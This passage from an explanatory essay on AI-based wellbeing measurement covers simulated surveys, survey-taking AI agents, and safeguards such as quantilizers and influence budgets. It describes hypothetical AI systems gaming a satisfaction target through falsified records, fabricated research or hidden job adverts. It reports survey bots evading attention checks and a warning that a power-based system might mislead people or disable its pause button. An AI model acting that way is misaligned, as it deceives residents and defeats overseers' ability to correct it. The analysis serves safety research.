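*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared this index with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. The index's scores for happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety were almost perfectly consistent with one another, but the wellbeing they implied correlated at only 0.25 with wellbeing in the survey, and the true correlation could be zero. The correlation for religious belief was higher, at 0.58.

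Some of the gap comes from measuring different things, since the survey asked about control over one's life and not about depression or anxiety. People who post with their location switched on are also an unusual group. Iacus and colleagues conclude that the index can complement surveys, which seems fair. Their result also shows the limits of internal checks, because five scores from one program can agree with each other and still poorly reflect how people rate their lives.

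Estimates for individuals are weak too. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., 2026) compared AI estimates of traits and emotional states with people's own reports. Leading general-purpose models had average correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. The paper's own model, built for the task, reached 0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation between people.

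### Faces, voices and wearables

Hibbard's proposal of 2001 relied on machines that would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Programs of this kind follow similar steps whatever the sensor:

1. A camera records the movement of the eyebrows and mouth, a microphone records pitch and speed, or a watch records heart rate and sweat.
2. Somebody labels a set of recordings with emotions. For faces, the labels often come from observers. For watches, they usually come from the wearers, who report their feelings several times a day.
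3. The program learns which patterns go with which labels, and applies them to new recordings.

A program trained on observers' labels learns how a face looks to other people, which may not be what the person feels. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary a lot between cultures and situations, and a scowl often means something else, such as concentration. A waiter may smile all evening because his job requires it.

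Wearables have a different weakness. A racing heart shows that the body is aroused, but the cause could be a first date, a flight of stairs or a threatening letter.

Software can also transcribe speech and give the text to a language model. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) tests twelve models this way. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, so "I'm fine" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears.

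### The EU's ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned supplying or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. It exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

The European Commission interprets the exception narrowly in its non-binding guidelines. An employer may not use it to monitor general stress levels or look for signs of burnout. The Act treats pain and tiredness as physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that detects a lorry driver falling asleep.

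The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. An AI manager in Europe therefore can't use a webcam to check whether staff are happy. The ban doesn't stop it from analysing the words in their emails, though data protection law may.

Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell people that it is analysing them. A city could therefore try to measure the mood of shoppers in a square, but not the mood of staff in the shops.

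### Predicting survey answers

Researchers can also use a language model to generate survey answers instead of collecting them from people. They describe a person to the model, such as a woman aged 25 to 34 with a full-time job, good health and a secondary education, and ask it to rate her life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Repeating this for thousands of profiles produces a simulated survey.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' predictions of wellbeing for 64,000 people in 64 countries with the people's own answers. The language models were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. Ordinary statistical models were off by an average of 1.37 points, though they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey.

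The errors followed a pattern:

- The language models did worst with people who rated their lives at 4 or lower.
- They gave too much weight to unemployment and poor health, and three of the four gave too much to education. All four gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had.
- They made countries look too similar. They overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and tended to underestimate it in Latin America.

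Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models on 93,901 people. All six correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied and that poorer people's answers vary more. But they slightly exaggerated the effect of income on average satisfaction, and their predictions varied far less than real answers. Within income groups, the typical standard deviation was 2.17 for people's answers and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the models' predictions.

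This matters most for finding people in trouble. If answers followed a bell curve around an average of 7, a standard deviation of 2.17 would put about 12% of people at 4 or lower after rounding, while a standard deviation of 0.86 would put about 0.2% there. A government that relied on the simulated figure could conclude that almost none of its citizens were deeply dissatisfied.

Similar problems arise when AI simulates respondents to opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", simulated versions of real people, and found that they estimated the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between groups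 and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 US Senate races in November 2026, simulated polls typically missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

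Companies are going ahead anyway, some more cautiously than others. The survey software company Qualtrics plans to launch a platform in 2027 that will include simulated experiences and replace separate survey applications, according to Research Live's *New Qualtrics platform will use digital twins to simulate experience*. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in depth and built an AI agent based on each person. The early results were good enough for Gallup to continue, but Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that it will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates.

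### AI agents that pose as people

Even an organisation that wants human answers may receive simulated ones. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to take online surveys. A language model answers as an invented person and keeps track of its earlier answers. Other software then enters the replies with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

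The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. When one question asked humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. Westwood also showed that the agent could shift the result of a poll if instructed to.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a commercial panel, where companies check identities and track devices over time. The distinction is reasonable, but one of these researchers works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

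Later in 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured the problem on seven platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they met in person, and kept five that these people almost never failed. One of the five checks for unnatural typing, and another hides instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one test varied widely:

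| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Failing the check doesn't prove that an AI agent answered, since a person who pastes in text can also fail. But the suspicious answers changed the results, because respondents who failed rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than those who passed did.

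One AI agent escaped detection, but its designer knew all the tests in advance, and each run cost $6.23 while the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, doubt that this expense will keep protecting surveys, because the cost of AI agents is falling fast.

People can also cheat without having AI complete the whole survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that in a pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that many apparent bots on Mechanical Turk were people in other countries answering for money.

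Official wellbeing surveys are safer from mass fraud if the statistical office chooses whom to invite, because thousands of AI agents can't sign themselves up. An invited person could still ask an AI assistant to fill in an online form. Stricter identity checks would help, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that undocumented workers and political minorities may refuse them, and surveys already struggle to reach these groups.

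### People whom surveys miss

Surveys have serious gaps that AI might help fill. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Many poor countries can't afford regular national surveys. A sensor might also pick up distress in someone with advanced dementia, who can't answer a questionnaire.

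AI can also produce results much faster. *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* estimates weekly depression and anxiety in US counties from about a billion tweets by 2 million people. The estimates were more reliable than the available survey measures. Estimated depression rose by 23% after major events. If a factory closes in March, an official could see signs of distress in April instead of waiting for an annual survey.

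This is the best argument for using AI to measure wellbeing, but it is stronger for AI's speed than for its ability to reach people whom surveys miss. People who never post are missing from the tweets as well as the survey. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found that language models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. When they told one model that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for the region improved but remained too high, and its predictions for Latin America also changed.

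### When one system acts and measures

These errors become more dangerous when the system that makes the estimates also makes the decisions. Suppose officials in the region of 1,000 people replace their survey with a language model's predictions, and let the governing system raise the predicted average from 6.5 to 7.0. The model's mistakes then offer it several ways to succeed:

- Changing the records. Powdthavee gave 2,000 profiles each of ten income positions in turn and left everything else the same. A higher stated income strongly raised the predicted satisfaction. If each step added a quarter of a point, moving everyone's recorded income up two steps would reach the target without making anyone richer.
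- Trading freedom for certificates. A model that underestimates freedom and overestimates education would favour compulsory evening courses, even if residents hated them.
- Planting evidence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed language models fabricated research papers on how life satisfaction varied with, for example, having a dinosaur as a companion. Three of the four models changed their predictions to match, including for similar statements that the papers never mentioned. A system that writes the reports its measuring model relies on could influence the estimates in the same way.
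- Suggesting cheerful words. If the score came from social media instead, an assistant on residents' phones could offer happier phrases whenever they wrote a post.

In a real survey, a woman who resented her evening course could answer 3, and enough answers like hers would show officials that something had gone wrong. The model may still predict 7 for her because she has a job, good health and now a certificate. If engineers then update the model using its own predictions, they will reinforce the mistake.

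Asking a second AI model might not reveal the problem either. The four models in the 64-country study each came from a different developer, and all underestimated how much freedom matters.

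## Ways to keep a welfare measure informative

If several AI models make the same mistake about freedom, officials need a check that doesn't depend on any of them. Some checks come from institutions, such as an independent statistical office or a vote. Others change the governing system's goal so that it gains less from misleading people. Each check guards against some failures but not others, as in the region of 1,000 people where officials told a system to raise average life satisfaction from 6.5 to 7.0.

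### An independent statistical office

The simplest remedy is to have a separate office run the survey instead of the AI system. The office would write the questions, choose whom to ask and when, and publish the results. In *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2011) suggest such a body for happiness data, modeled on independent central banks.

British unemployment figures are a cautionary example. In the 1980s the government stopped counting people who had registered as unemployed and instead counted those who claimed unemployment benefit. Any rule that made benefits harder to get then also lowered the official unemployment figure. The government changed the rules many times, and all but one of the changes lowered the figure.

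An independent office in the region would stop the system from dropping 100 unhappy people from the survey or ringing residents just after a football win. The office would need its own population register, because a system that controls the address list can still decide who gets a letter. But it couldn't stop the system from hiding job adverts, spreading false news about the pension fund or raising rents to drive unhappy people out. The office would measure the resulting satisfaction accurately and report that the target had been reached.

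Governments can also take over a statistical office, as Argentina's did in 2007. Outsiders exposed the false inflation figures by collecting prices from supermarket websites, and private organisations can provide a similar check on official wellbeing figures. Carnegie UK's *UK wellbeing falls as living standards decline and discrimination rises* (2026) reports that social and economic wellbeing fell over the past year, while environmental and democratic wellbeing did not improve. Carnegie UK is a foundation, so ministers can't reword its questions, though it has its own views about what matters.

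No office can make people answer wellbeing surveys honestly. Some auctions give bidders a reason to be truthful by charging the highest bidder only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, knows of no equivalent for wellbeing surveys.

Frey and Stutzer suggest interviewing people in depth and keeping surveys separate from particular policies. Residents have less reason to exaggerate their misery if a low score doesn't bring their district a grant, but officials then can't use the scores to decide which districts need help. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that the effectiveness of such safeguards "remains to be tested".

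### Withholding some of the indicators

A score based on several indicators is less likely to omit something people value. Carnegie UK's *What is collective wellbeing?* gives social, economic, environmental and democratic outcomes equal prominence. Carnegie UK wants governments across the UK to use this framework as their main approach to governing AI, according to TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026). But an AI system that has access to all the indicators can search for the easiest way to raise each one.

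Officials could withhold some welfare measures from the system. AI developers do something similar when they test a model on examples that they left out of its training. For example, the system might have access to a region's figures for life satisfaction and employment, while an auditor tracks sleep, savings and how many people move away. If satisfaction rose by half a point and nothing else improved, the auditor would have a reason to investigate.

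Secret indicators are hard to reconcile with democracy because residents can't debate a measure they don't know about. One compromise would be to publish a long list and randomly draw the ones that count after the year ends. For example, an auditor could draw three of the 59 measures that the Office for National Statistics covers. If the AI system had let 20 of the 59 get worse, there would be a 72% chance of drawing at least one of them, but the chance would be only about 5% if it had let a single measure get worse.

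Withheld indicators also become less useful as officials act on them. Suppose officials test ten versions of the system, none of which helps, and keep the one with the best result on a withheld survey. If the random error in each result has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the winner will appear to add about 0.15 points on average. Withholding the survey from the system doesn't prevent this, because officials used the survey to choose the winner. They would need a fresh survey to find out whether the gain was real.

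### Randomised trials with long follow-up

A good year for the economy could raise satisfaction whatever the system did. To isolate the system's effect, officials could introduce it in randomly chosen districts and compare them with the rest. They should follow everyone who lived in either group of districts at the start, including those who leave, so that the system can't raise measured satisfaction by replacing unhappy residents with happier newcomers.

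Such trials are expensive. Life satisfaction reflects everything in a person's life, so the effect of one policy is hard to see. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 points. It needs more if officials randomise whole districts, because neighbours tend to have similar lives.

Stutzer also doubts that results carry over easily from one setting to another. One study found that the extra year of compulsory schooling Britain introduced in the 1970s raised life satisfaction, and another found that the extra year lowered it. Neither finding would help much in predicting the effect of starting school a year earlier. Researchers also often run trials where they expect the largest benefits and the keenest participants.

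A policy can also have different effects once it applies to everyone. Stronger job protection makes employed people more secure, but it can make employers reluctant to hire. A trial that covered a few firms might show the first effect but not the second.

For an AI system, the larger problem is that a trial can show what changed people's answers, but not whether their lives improved. If the system persuaded residents to expect less, its districts would score higher, and auditors would correctly conclude from the trial that the system caused the rise. They would still need evidence on health, savings and freedom. Long follow-up gives hidden harm time to appear, but the developer might replace the software before a five-year trial ended.

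### Asking people later, with the facts

A resident who believes false news about his pension may be grateful to the system that spread it. Asking him again in three years would help only if somebody had told him the truth by then. A fairer test could work like this:

1. Before the system starts, an independent office records what residents want and what kinds of influence they would object to.
2. The system's operators keep a log of what it showed each resident and what it hid. Outside inspectors check the log.
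3. Three years later, the office shows the log to a random half of the residents. It then asks everybody whether they approve of how the system treated them.

If 80% of people who had not seen the log approved, but only 35% of those who had seen it did, much of the approval would depend on people not knowing what was in it. Similarly, people rating their conversations with Claude could lower their ratings for advice they had come to regret, but not for false beliefs they still held.

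Kanwal and Tran use later approval to limit the system by requiring that a person's regret about what it did stay below a set level. They acknowledge that the result depends on when somebody asks, since a person may welcome a change after one year and regret it after ten. One of their alternatives is to require approval over a period instead of on one date.

Learning the facts can't reverse how a person has changed, however. A resident who has lost interest in the city may read that the system hid job adverts from him and say he is glad it did. The office can compare this with what he wanted at the start, but if the two conflict, someone has to decide which judgement counts. Learning the facts may also hurt people, as when a lonely man finds out that software wrote his friends' messages and loses the comfort they gave him.

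### Giving people the decision

These four remedies still allow officials to treat a score as the goal. Frey and Stutzer want happiness research to inform democratic decisions, never to replace them. They accept that surveys can measure how much aircraft noise or unemployment hurts people, but they object to a government that adds up the answers and chooses whatever gives the highest total. Stutzer writes that this reduces citizens to "metric stations", which supply readings but have no say.

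He and Frey separate the choice of basic rules from everyday politics. In their view, people should agree on the rules before knowing how they will be affected personally. Everyday decisions then follow those rules, and politicians, officials and voters can all use findings about happiness in their arguments.

Compensation for accidents shows why the order matters, because people could agree on a fair rule more easily before any of them knew who would have an accident. Many people who become disabled recover much of their earlier life satisfaction, but some adapt faster than others. If courts compensated victims for lost happiness, they would pay less to those who adapted quickly, which would give victims a reason to exaggerate their misery. It also isn't obvious that people should receive less money because they adapt well, and adding up happiness scores can't settle that.

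Some evidence suggests that having a say is valuable in itself. In Switzerland, people are more satisfied with their lives in cantons where citizens have more rights to propose laws and vote on them. The link is stronger for Swiss citizens than for foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote. Cantons also differ in other ways, such as language and culture, so the rights may not explain the whole difference.

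A field experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken provides better evidence. He randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote. The villages chose similar projects either way, but people who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair. These results concern satisfaction with a project, not with life as a whole. Even so, if an AI system had picked the same projects, villagers might have been less satisfied than if they had voted, and comparing the projects would not have revealed the difference.

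Voting is slow, and majorities can neglect minorities, children and people who haven't been born yet. A system that controls the news can also influence votes as well as survey answers. Residents could vote on goals, minimum thresholds and what the system must never do, but they couldn't vote on every bus timetable, so the system would still need some rule for the many small decisions.

### Choosing from the best few per cent

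That rule doesn't have to be "pick the highest score". The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Designers choose a source of fairly safe options, such as policies that experienced officials have proposed.
2. The system scores the options and ranks them.
3. It picks one at random from the top few per cent.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposed policies exploits a flaw in the measure, and these policies always score very high. If the system picks at random from the top-scoring 5%, at most 1 in 50 of its options exploit the flaw. In general, picking at random from the top fraction q makes the expected harm at most 1/q times what it would be if the system picked at random from all the proposals. This limit holds even if designers don't know in advance what the harm would be.

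The table uses the earlier example, in which policy benefits follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column adds the assumption that policies which exploit the flaw do 20 units of harm on average.

| How the system chooses | Chance of exploiting the flaw | Expected benefit if such policies average 0 | Expected benefit if they average −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0 | −0.02 |
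| From the top 10% | 1% | 1.74 | 1.54 |
| From the top 5% | 2% | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| From the top 1% | 10% | 2.43 | 0.43 |
| Highest score among 10,000 | Almost 100% | About 0 | About −20 |

This caution makes the system pass over excellent policies. If the measure had no flaws, choosing the best of 10,000 policies would give an expected benefit of about 3.9, while choosing at random from the top 5% would give about 2.1.

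Taylor's guarantee is a mathematical result, so whether it helps in practice also depends on how safe the starting options are, and therefore on who chooses their source. If officials already hold their surveys on sunny Sundays, their past proposals will include plenty of manipulation. The protection also weakens with repeated use. If each decision drawn from the top 5% has a 2% chance of exploiting the flaw, the chance of exploiting it at least once over 20 separate decisions is 33%.

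### Taking away the reward for changing people

A quantilizer limits the search but can still reward a system for changing what people want. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a remedy for this, which they call path-specific objectives. It uses the same kind of arrow diagrams as the work on reward tampering. In the region, hiding job adverts raises the score along this path:

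action → what residents want → satisfaction → score

Better housing raises it along another:

action → residents' homes → satisfaction → score

Designers stop changes in residents' wants from affecting the score, but still count changes in their lives. They predict what residents would have wanted without the system, then score its actions by how well the resulting lives would suit people with those wants. In this calculation, the residents still want to leave, so hiding the adverts earns 0 points instead of 500. A fast train to the city would raise the score.

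This removes the system's reason to change people's wants, but those wants may still change. If the system closed the local station to save money, residents might gradually forget about the city. The system would get no credit for their forgetting, but nothing would prevent it.

The method also relies on a prediction of how residents would have answered without the system, which nobody can check directly. A comparison district without the system could provide a rough estimate for groups, but not for individuals. Designers also have to decide which paths to higher satisfaction are acceptable. They want to reward increases that come from better homes but not from lower standards, and research on how people use happiness scales shows that the two are hard to tell apart.

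### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran don't try to remove the incentive completely. Instead, they limit how much a system may change people. Their rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as no intervention. If d is the distance between the two in a given month, the system must meet two conditions:

- The sum of d over all months is no more than B, the total budget.
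- In every month, d is less than a fixed cap.

Suppose residents rate their wish to live in the city from 0 to 10, and the average would stay at 6 without the system. The system lowers it to 5.7 in the first month and keeps it there. The distance is 0.3 each month, so the system exceeds a budget of 3 in the eleventh month. A lasting change uses up more of the budget than a brief one of the same size.

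The formula has two weaknesses that its designers could fix. The monthly cap limits how far someone can be from the baseline at any time, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 0.5, the system could make a change of 0.4 overnight. The rule also compares averages, so a plan that was equally likely to turn a moderate person into a passionate supporter or a passionate opponent of a policy might leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget.

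The main objection is that someone has to choose the baseline. For a school, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, since a school is meant to change its pupils. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention fails when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. If a town's residents had grown up believing that girls don't need an education, changing their minds would count against the budget. Officials could make an exception, but they would then be deciding whose views need changing.

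Kanwal and Tran add a separate limit for beliefs, which bars the system from acting in ways expected to increase factual errors that shape what people want. This would rule out the false story about the pension fund if believing it changed what residents wanted, even slightly. The limit applies only to facts, not moral disagreements, and it needs a trustworthy source for those facts. They offer the whole proposal as a sketch, without experiments or recommended values for the limits.

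### Rewarding people's power to choose

Another approach leaves people's satisfaction out of the AI system's goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes rewarding the system for how many goals people can reach. The system doesn't try to find out which goal anyone has, so it gains nothing by persuading people to want something easier. Hiding job adverts would lower its score, because people can't take a job they don't know about.

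They start with the probability that a person could achieve each possible goal if she tried. In their main version, the system squares these probabilities and adds them up:

X = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

A woman who can certainly get either of two jobs has an X of 1² + 1² = 2. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two jobs, she can try for any of four jobs with a probability of one half, and her X is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options than to unreliable ones.

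It may seem that this system would bury people in options. Heitzig and Potham avoid that by assuming that people make mistakes, and make more of them when they face a long list. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option:

| Number of options | Chance that she picks the one she wants | X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 3.5 |
| 19 | 53% | 5.3 |
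| 100 | 17% | 2.8 |

The system would offer her about 19 options. People who make more mistakes would get shorter lists.

The system combines people's scores in a way that protects those who have least. In the recommended version, it tries to minimize the sum of 1/X across everyone. If two people each have two certain options, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking one option from the first person while raising the second person's total to 1,000 would change the sum to 1 + 1/1,000, which is worse. No gain for someone who already has a choice can make up for reducing another person's options to one.

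Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from a green square. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, open the door and step out of the way. This shows that such a goal can produce useful help, but the simulation contained only one person and one door.

More options don't always make people better off. A man may be able to join any club in town and still be lonely, and hedonists would say that only the loneliness matters. Someone who gambles too much may benefit when a casino agrees to turn him away. The method can handle part of the gambler's case, because the system also takes into account his power later in life, and he will have fewer choices once he has lost his savings. A harder problem is that the sum gives every goal the same weight. Being able to see one's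 daughter counts the same as being able to choose a particular ice cream, unless the designers define the list of goals to prevent this.

Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that the system might mislead people about how others will behave if false expectations helped them cooperate. It might also disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very helpful, or become more powerful than the people it serves, for example by doing research that people cannot understand. Heitzig and Potham recommend that the system choose high-scoring actions more often than low-scoring ones without always picking the highest, partly because the measure may leave out important kinds of power.

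The system also computes the score from its own model of what people can do. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a model that is convenient but wrong, which they call "wishful thinking". If the model overestimated how well an 80-year-old woman could use a phone app, the system would count every bus and clinic in the app as an option she had. To find the mistake, someone outside the system would have to watch her try to book a bus.
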